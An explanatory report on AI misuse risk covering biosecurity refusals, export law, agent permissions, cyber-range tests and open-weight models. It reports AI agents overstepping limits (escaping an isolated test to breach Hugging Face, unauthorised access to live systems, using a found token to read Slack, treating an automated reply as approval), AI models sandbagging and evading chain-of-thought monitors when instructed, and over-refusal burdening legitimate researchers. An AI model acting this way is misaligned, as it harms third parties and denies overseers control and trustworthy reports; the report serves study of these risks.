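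The filters also remove knowledge that honest virologists want a model to have. It might be better to restrict a small amount of especially risky data at its source. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to govern certain biological data the way hospitals protect sensitive health records. As with the bird flu papers, the restrictions have to be in place before the data is published.

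### Wrong refusals and managed access

A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Wybitul calls this the dual-use dilemma. A system that judges only the words of a question will refuse some legitimate users and answer some dangerous ones, however strict the company makes it.

There is little good data on how much harm wrong refusals do. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. But an average over all users can hide a large burden on a few. If biologists accounted for 1% of conversations and received all of the extra refusals, the classifiers would block 38% of their conversations. The true share is probably much lower, since most biology has little to do with pathogens, but the burden surely falls mostly on people who study infectious disease.

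A refusal may delay a student by a few minutes, but it could delay a laboratory that relies on a model to analyse an outbreak by days. As models improve, a refusal sets researchers back further because they lose the help of a better assistant. Some researchers will switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and in those cases the refusal does not protect anyone.

The safeguards of 2025 may have been both too weak and too strict. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses. They were answering test questions, many of which a model ought to answer for a biology student, so the result mostly shows that a novice with a respectable-looking question met few obstacles.

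Managed access is meant to avoid the dilemma by checking who is asking. In Wybitul's version, ordinary questions need no check. If a classifier detects that an answer is entering a high-risk field, such as advanced virology, the system checks whether the user has a verified connection to a suitable institution. It answers and keeps a record if the user has one, and otherwise stops and explains which verification is missing. It refuses clearly harmful requests even from verified users. Rauba and colleagues propose going further by reducing the internal computation a model can use for a given request, so that an unverified user would reach a weaker model. They have shown that this works in principle, but have not shown that it can protect a commercial chatbot.

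Companies and governments have started to offer managed access on a small scale. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will seek to give it trusted access to its most advanced models.

Verification requires users to give up some privacy, and it favours people at well-known universities over independent researchers and laboratories in poorer countries. As with DNA orders, it also does little to stop insiders at trusted institutions.

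### People who have already asked

Several attackers and suspected attackers have consulted chatbots. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier killed himself in a vehicle that then exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI replied that the answers contained publicly available information and warnings. In May 2025 a man died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors accused another man of sending him large amounts of a chemical ingredient.

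Only one reported case involves a biological toxin. Digi24 says that in 2025 police in India investigated a doctor and others who had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to find out how to make ricin, a deadly poison. It isn't clear whether the answers helped them.

As with the bomb manuals of the 1990s, a chatbot conversation on a suspect's phone doesn't show that he needed the answer. In the American cases, much of what the attackers wanted to know was available from a web search, so they probably used the chatbot much as they would have used a library. Chatbots leave better evidence than books, because the conversation records what a person asked and when.

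In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scientists had bypassed safeguards, including some meant to block users in certain parts of the world. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended any harm.

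In one case, researchers were planning experiments that might have helped a dangerous bird flu virus adapt to mammals, according to Digi24. Laboratories also do such work to prepare for pandemics, as the two bird flu teams did in 2011. Anthropic could see the questions and the attempts to avoid its restrictions, but not what the scientists wanted the answers for. Knowing where they worked wouldn't have revealed their purpose either, since a weapons programme would probably employ scientists at a real institution.

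Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company acted although no law required it to. Another company could have seen the same conversations and done nothing.

### Whether export law reaches the answers

American export rules may already apply to some of a language model's answers. They cover technical information as well as goods, and the rules that once stopped Philip Karn from exporting a disk of encryption code don't depend on who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules therefore apply to text from a language model if it would help someone make a controlled weapon or component.

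The Law Reform Institute tested whether publicly available models from four leading American developers would answer dangerous questions. An expert on the rules judged that every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to trick the models. They didn't check the answers by building anything, so some may have been wrong.

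If a user in another country gets such an answer, it has been exported. According to Just Security, the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model, since the user is the recipient and the company decides who gets access. Civil liability doesn't require intent, so the company could be liable even if the user used deception to get the answer. Giving controlled information to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, which affects the many foreign engineers at AI companies.

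The companies' best defence is that the rules exclude published information, and models learn largely from published text. If a model repeats what is in a public library, the exclusion should usually apply. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a reply to one person isn't a publication, because the public can't read it. The defence therefore weakens as a chatbot behaves more like a tutor.

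Complying with the rules would be very hard, because deciding whether they cover a single document can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent. A company could refuse every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other controlled fields, but its model would be much less useful to engineers, who could turn to foreign models instead. The Just Security article recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and accept that no filter will catch everything. When the article was published, neither responsible agency had issued authoritative guidance.

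In June 2026 the government used export controls much more bluntly, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) quotes the company as saying the government gave no specific details of its national security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer on 12 June, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation.

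The order applied to the models as a whole, so for 18 days it blocked recipes and homework help along with anything dangerous. It did not settle whether a particular answer needs a licence. If the government started licensing answers, it would probably face the objection Daniel Bernstein raised about encryption code, that officials may not require people to get permission before sharing ideas. No court has decided how far this principle protects text that a model writes for a single user.

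## AI agents that can carry out the task

A chatbot can explain how to do something, but a person still has to do it. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. Depending on its tools, it may run programs, use websites, send messages or operate machines. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and a malicious user could have one carry out much of an attack.

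In the formula from the first section, a chatbot mainly raises the chance of having usable instructions. An agent can also raise the chance of carrying them out, because the user no longer has to understand or perform each step. Most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had advice but failed to complete the work, and an agent with suitable tools could do much of what they could not. The harm an agent can do then depends heavily on what it can access.

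### Knowledge, ability and permission

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an AI system's effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. For an agent, it helps to separate:

- what the model knows, such as how a common type of security flaw works
- what it can do with its tools, such as find that flaw in a particular program
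- what the people in charge have permitted it to reach, such as one test computer.

An AI agent's knowledge, ability, and access to other systems can change separately. A company can make a model more capable without teaching it anything new, by giving it better tools or more time to work. It can also connect the model to more systems without changing the model itself.

People set an agent's permissions either by telling it which systems are off limits or by putting up a barrier, such as running it on a computer with no network connection. If the agent misreads or ignores an instruction, a barrier still works unless it has a gap that nobody noticed.

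OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a small example from simulated office work. A user asked GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. The user hadn't clearly permitted this, but the token gave Astra access. Such behaviour was rare. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 tasks at this severity or higher, compared with 73 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

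### One model under three sets of permissions

Suppose someone asks a model to break into a small company's network, and the model doesn't refuse. What happens next depends on its permissions:

| Permissions | What the model can do | What the person must still do | Who may be able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Explain the method and write code | Run everything and report the results back | The AI company, the target's defenders |
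| Isolated computer | Also test its code on a copy of the target's software | Take the result elsewhere and use it | The same, plus whoever runs the isolated computer |
| Open internet | Also act against the target directly | Set the goal and pay for the computing | The same as for text only, plus internet and hosting companies |

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the intrusion takes 20 steps and one failed step ends the attempt. The person completes each step 80% of the time with written help, and the model 97% of the time with tools. On the isolated computer, the model does the first 12 steps and the person does the last eight.

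- Text only: 0.80²⁰ ≈ 1%
- Isolated computer: 0.97¹² × 0.80⁸ ≈ 12%
- Open internet: 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases, but wider permissions raise the chance of success almost fiftyfold. The benefit is much smaller for an expert who already completes 97% of the steps. The expert would mostly save time, which could still matter if it let one person attack many targets at once.

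Researchers usually want to test a dangerous ability on an isolated computer, but isolation is hard to get right. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described placing an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. AISI found that, despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

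### Tests of computer intrusion

Computer intrusion is the clearest case of an agent doing the whole task, because the code that describes an attack also carries it out. Someone with a bomb recipe still needs chemicals, and someone with a gun file still needs a printer, but an intrusion requires a computer and a connection to the target, and an agent may already have both. In the encryption cases, a person still had to compile a program and get it working, whereas an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

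AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI reported on a harder range, Zero Energy.

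| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
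| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may have done better than the older one partly by chance. Small gains in reliability on each step also have large effects over a long task. If every step were equally hard, a model would need about a 96% chance of completing each one to finish all 32 steps three times in ten, and about a 98% chance to finish six times in ten.

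The conditions in the spring tests favoured the attacker. AISI told the models to attack and started them inside the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI expected that more tokens would have improved the results.

The missing defenders matter a lot because software can retry after failing. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. But if there is a 50% chance after each failure that somebody notices and shuts the attacker out for good, even an attacker who never gives up succeeds only about 46% of the time.

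Zero Energy was meant to be a more realistic test. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the two Astra models had no login details and had to take administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed theories about the systems, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

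AISI had planned to use the range for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. But the test left out much of what protects a real company. Individual machines had automated protection, but there was no security team. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the network used none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that future versions of the test will include starting points both outside and inside the network.

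Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. His advice, mostly about reducing what an attacker can reach, was to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old ones offline, and deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

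A separate test by the security company Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the highest level. The safest conclusion is that the best models of late 2026 can take over a small network if they start with some access to it and nobody is watching, but that their success against an alert security team is largely untested.

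### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents difficult security problems to solve in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but they got out.

Fortune (2026) reports that the models planned and carried out the attack on their own. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken out of an internal security test.

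On paper, the agents had permission to attack only their test problems. What they could actually reach included another company. Two other organisations that test models had similar failures for different reasons:

| Who ran or commissioned the test | Intended limit | Why the agents could reach further |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An isolated test environment | The agents got out of it |
| Anthropic | A test environment run by another company | A setup error left it connected to the internet |
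| AISI | A simulated network | AISI allowed internet access and relied on instructions |

Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Help Net Security. In AISI's tests of seven models, ten of the 122 runs included unauthorised actions on live systems. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't but, OpenAI notes, didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

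These incidents happened in tests designed to find out how much damage a model could do. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But testers often switch such safeguards off to measure a model's full ability, so the test environment has to contain the model without them.

### Whether clearer instructions are enough

AISI then studied how Astra behaves when the limits are unclear. It simulated difficult security tests in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to have been left available by accident. Other models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. AISI looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

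In results OpenAI published with Astra's release, the model behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Adding a sentence or two to the instructions therefore cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. But a company that ran 10,000 such tasks at the lower rate would still expect about 40 attacks, so it would also want a barrier.

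A fuller AISI report on 28 September gave a higher rate. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The two sets of figures probably come from different mixes of scenarios, so comparing results within each set is more useful than comparing the sets with each other.

Astra often requested permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Requesting permission is useful, but it only protects anyone if a person reads the request and can refuse it.

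OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. After the July incident, the company built a test that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Both results can be true, because a model can improve on the failure its developer has studied and still do badly on another. OpenAI modelled its test on one known incident, while AISI's covered a different kind of attack.

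Astra may also have realised that AISI's environment was simulated, and might have behaved better on the real internet. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results, but notes that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before attacking them. Such behaviour also occurs outside simulations: Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

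### What changed at OpenAI

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation, network controls and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In August OpenAI also announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached its highest level of concern about cybersecurity. It then tightened the rules for internal use. Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before most employees could use it, and OpenAI encrypted the stored copies. Monitoring software began checking everything the model did with tools and alerting staff who could stop it. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet these rules until it complied.

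Most of these changes restrict what the model can access or make it easier to notice when it exceeds its limits. The main exception is training the model further to respect those limits, which is meant to work even where the restrictions have a gap.

The monitoring relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but Astra's reasoning reveals misconduct less often than that of earlier models. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it, and could sometimes get past them while carrying out sabotage tasks. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show how often it would do so unprompted.

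### Releasing Astra without its advanced cyber functions

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI says Astra can do the first of these "with the right tools and access", so the rating describes what the model could do if someone gave it those tools and that access.

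OpenAI then released Astra widely but kept its advanced cyber functions for a much smaller group. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the general release went first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak, then to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days. Daybreak gives cybersecurity defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains the two tiers the programme has had since August.

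| Who | What OpenAI offered |
|---|---|
| General users | Astra with its cyber restrictions |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions, with Astra's advanced functions to follow |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for confirming exploits and more advanced research |
| A small group of testers | Astra's advanced cyber functions from the start |

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version of Astra will review code and help fix flaws but will not write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI has put the limit roughly between finding a weakness and using it. This limit is sensible but imperfect, because knowing where a flaw is gives an attacker a good start, and defenders often need a working demonstration to find out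 whether a flaw is serious.

OpenAI restricts cyber help through managed access, refusals and classifiers, much as it does for biology. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past OpenAI's other checks. For accounts that look risky, the company refuses a wider range of requests and examines more of the user's history, which helps against someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

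OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company also monitors all outside use of Astra with tools and can stop an agent partway through a task. While a chatbot's developer can judge only the words of a request and an answer, an agent's developer can also see what the agent does and has many chances to notice a long attack. However, the system will sometimes interrupt innocent work, including work unrelated to security.

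Defenders had complained about refusals before Astra. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), restrictions on American models hindered Hugging Face when it investigated the attack on its own systems, and it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An established security company can apply for vetted access in advance, but a small business that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply.

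OpenAI has kept the same approach for later models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with stricter safeguards on risky cyber requests and required extra vetting for wider access. The version that solved Zero Energy didn't have the public model's restrictions. An ordinary customer who asked for the same attack would face those restrictions, and would also need to get into the target's network and avoid its security team.

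### Models that direct laboratories

Agents can also affect the physical world if somebody connects them to machines. In an autonomous laboratory, robots carry out experiments with little or no human help. Some of these are cloud laboratories, whose customers send instructions over the internet and get data back. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI tools in such laboratories could propose and run experiments that people did not explicitly request.

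In February 2026 OpenAI described a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins with machinery taken from cells, without keeping the cells alive. The researchers connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper mixture for making a harmless protein. The model designed a batch of experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, it had cut the cost of making the protein to 40% below the previous best.

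This went well beyond the advice on copying DNA that GPT-5 had given to scientists in 2025, because the model's designs went to robots. But it still depended on other people and machines at nearly every stage:

| Part of the work | Who did it or controlled it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The researchers |
| Designing the experiments and interpreting the results | GPT-5 |
| Checking each design before it ran | Software |
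| Preparing and loading the chemicals | Laboratory staff |
| Carrying out the reactions | Ginkgo's robots |
| Refusing or stopping the work | Ginkgo, which ran the laboratory, and OpenAI, which ran the model |

The software checked whether the robots could physically carry out a design. A check for dangerous experiments would need different criteria, but it could be added at the same step, since every design already had to pass through it. The staff also had some control because the model could use only the chemicals they supplied. It couldn't have grown a pathogen unless someone had put one in the laboratory.

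The project doesn't show how well a model would do at a long biological task with many different stages. It tested one protein, and the robots repeated the same kind of reaction thousands of times. Such repetitive work suits automation much better than the varied work in the 2025 trial. People still had to improve the laboratory procedures.

An automated laboratory could do skilled lab work for an outsider who lacks the years of training. Its operator then becomes one of the most important control points, because it can check who the customer is, limit the materials in stock, record each run and refuse suspicious work. The hardest requests to judge would be ones that look harmless separately, especially if a customer split a project among several laboratories. DNA suppliers have the same problem with split orders, but they at least have lists of dangerous sequences to check against. The new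 American screening policy covers purchases of DNA and the machines that make it, but not which experiments a cloud laboratory should refuse.

Agents may also make it harder to restrict biological design software. A developer can publish a paper about a tool and limit the tool itself to approved users, but a capable agent may be able to rebuild it from the paper. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether agents could do this for six biological AI models. A version of Astra trained not to refuse requests reached 83% of the performance reported in the original papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Withholding these tools while publishing their methods therefore offers less protection than before, though laboratories can still refuse to make what the tools design.

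## Model weights that anyone can download

Training an AI model produces its weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers or publish them. If it publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model.

Weights are hard to classify as either information or capability. People can copy them as easily as a document, at almost no cost. A model with 40 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. But reading the numbers would teach a person almost nothing. The file is useful because a computer can run it, and the running model can answer questions or, with the right tools, carry out a task. Weights therefore differ both from recipes, which leave the work to the reader, and from centrifuges, which do work but have to be built individually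 in a factory.

The first copy of an advanced model's weights is still very expensive to produce. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, explained in January 2025 that outsiders can often read about a model's design or reverse-engineer it, but that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of specialised chips. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can skip that stage. Like plutonium, the weights are hard to produce, but they can be sent over the internet.

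### What a host can do and a publisher can't

A closed model runs on computers its developer controls. Customers reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. The developer can therefore change or stop the service.

Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the models had been out for only a few days and restricting them by nationality was difficult. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The shutdown worked because every customer depended on Anthropic's computers. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, it could not have recalled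 the copies people had downloaded.

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | Refusal training, plus classifiers the host can update | Refusal training, which users can often undo |
| Noticing misuse | The host can read and record requests | Nobody can, if the user runs it privately |
| Excluding a user | The host closes the account | The user doesn't need an account |
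| Fixing a weak safeguard | The host changes it for everyone | Old copies keep the weakness |
| Withdrawing the model | The host turns it off | The publisher can only stop offering new copies |

Some of these controls still work when people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which can keep records and close accounts. But a user can avoid the company by running the model privately. Controls can then apply only to the hardware and whatever else the user's plan requires.

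Hardware is only a temporary obstacle to running these models. The largest open models need servers with several data-centre chips, but people can rent them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

Other safeguards protect people better against some harms than others. Suppliers and laboratories can still refuse someone who wants to make a pathogen, but stopping a computer intrusion falls mostly to the network's defenders.

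### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models have usually been closed, and open ones have reached similar results some months later. Researchers estimate this lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then comparing the release dates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
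| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Computer intrusion and related skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The general estimates come from an index that combines many tests. In the first months of 2026, the average gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

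*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network described in the previous section, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

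In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The newer range overlaps with that one and is based on two models, so it is plausible but not certain that the lag has shrunk. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the long end of AISI's range, though it uses different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

Open models can also be only months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. Closed models improved unusually quickly in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, later beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by a wide margin in a joint British and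 American evaluation reported by The Decoder. It also complied with requests for help with offensive cyber work.

Open models may be dangerous even before they catch up with closed ones, because they are cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help the attacker if the model sometimes succeeds, but they are mostly wasted on a task it can't do.

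### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without the same safeguards.

Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find 1,000 serious flaws, then fix 15% of the remaining ones each month. If an equally capable open model appears after ten months, attackers will find 197 flaws still open. They will find 321 if it appears after seven months, and 522 if it appears after four. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few months matter. The example assumes defenders get the closed model promptly. A hospital that can't get access, or has nobody to install the repairs, gains little from a delay in the open model's release.

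Published security fixes can help attackers before users receive them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

The same lag would be much less useful in biology, where most defences take longer to build. The American rules on DNA screening described earlier take 340 days to phase in, longer than any lag in the table, and a new vaccine or law can take even longer. AISI's estimates cover only cyber skills, so they don't show how long biological defenders would have.

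### The benefits and the argument over marginal risk

Open weights have substantial advantages for honest users. AISI points out that an organisation can run a model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work and pay only for computing. The developer also can't change or withdraw a model that people depend on. The customers who lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days could have kept using it if they had had the weights. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires direct access to the weights.

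Defenders use open models too, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can help stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both views.

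Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open models often failed to compare them with search engines, books and existing closed models. Uplift depends on the same comparison. If equally good help is available elsewhere, restricting a model mainly burdens honest users.

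How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A closed model may contain more knowledge than an open one but refuse to help, so the weaker open model could add more to what an attacker can do. Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide a large increase. If ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, every publisher can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the chance ends up 2.6 times as high. A useful assessment would therefore compare a model both with its current rivals and with what was available at a fixed earlier date.

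Competition weakens the case for withholding weights, since another developer may publish a similar model a few months later. But those months may be worth having if defenders use them. A developer can also host a model first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. Waiting keeps the choice open, because a developer can't retract weights after publishing them.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

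A developer can make an open model safer by leaving dangerous data out of its training. As described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of the training data for language models, and found it hard to teach the models that material afterward. The best-known attempt to do this with a biological model is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford, Nvidia and others released with open weights in February 2025.

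Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and related sequences. It can predict the effects of mutations and generate new sequences. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The released model did poorly when the developers tested it on proteins from human viruses, so the omission had the intended effect at first.

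The effect of excluding viral data from a model's training doesn't seem to last very well. In 2025 James Black and colleagues further trained a smaller version of Evo 2 on human viruses and found that it regained some of the missing ability, including on a virus they had left out of the additional training. Boyi Wei and colleagues also found that further training could restore some of the excluded knowledge, sometimes quickly. They found signs that the original model had picked up some relevant patterns even without the viral data.

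Both teams measured predictions on a computer. They didn't show that anyone could use a retrained model to design a working human virus, and the recovered ability Black's team measured was modest. The result still counts against relying on data exclusion alone, because the genomes of many human viruses are public and a skilled user can retrain a model on the data its developers left out.

It isn't clear why the filtered language models held up better than Evo 2. The researchers tested different kinds of knowledge in different ways, and Evo 2 may benefit more from general patterns that viruses share with other organisms.

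Developers can't easily forbid further training, because it is one of the main reasons scientists want the weights. The scientists who designed working viruses that infect bacteria did so with Evo models they had trained further. Excluding data on human viruses also hinders vaccine researchers, who have to add it back if they want to study those viruses. The exclusion probably stops some unskilled users and delays others. Much then depends on whether a DNA supplier recognises a dangerous order.

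### The American export rule for weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced models. BIS wanted to keep the chips and weights away from China and other countries of concern. It argued that stolen weights were riskier than diverted chips because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

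The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie, a law firm. BIS used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, explains that an exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export these weights to most destinations. The rule added no restrictions on using a model through an API.

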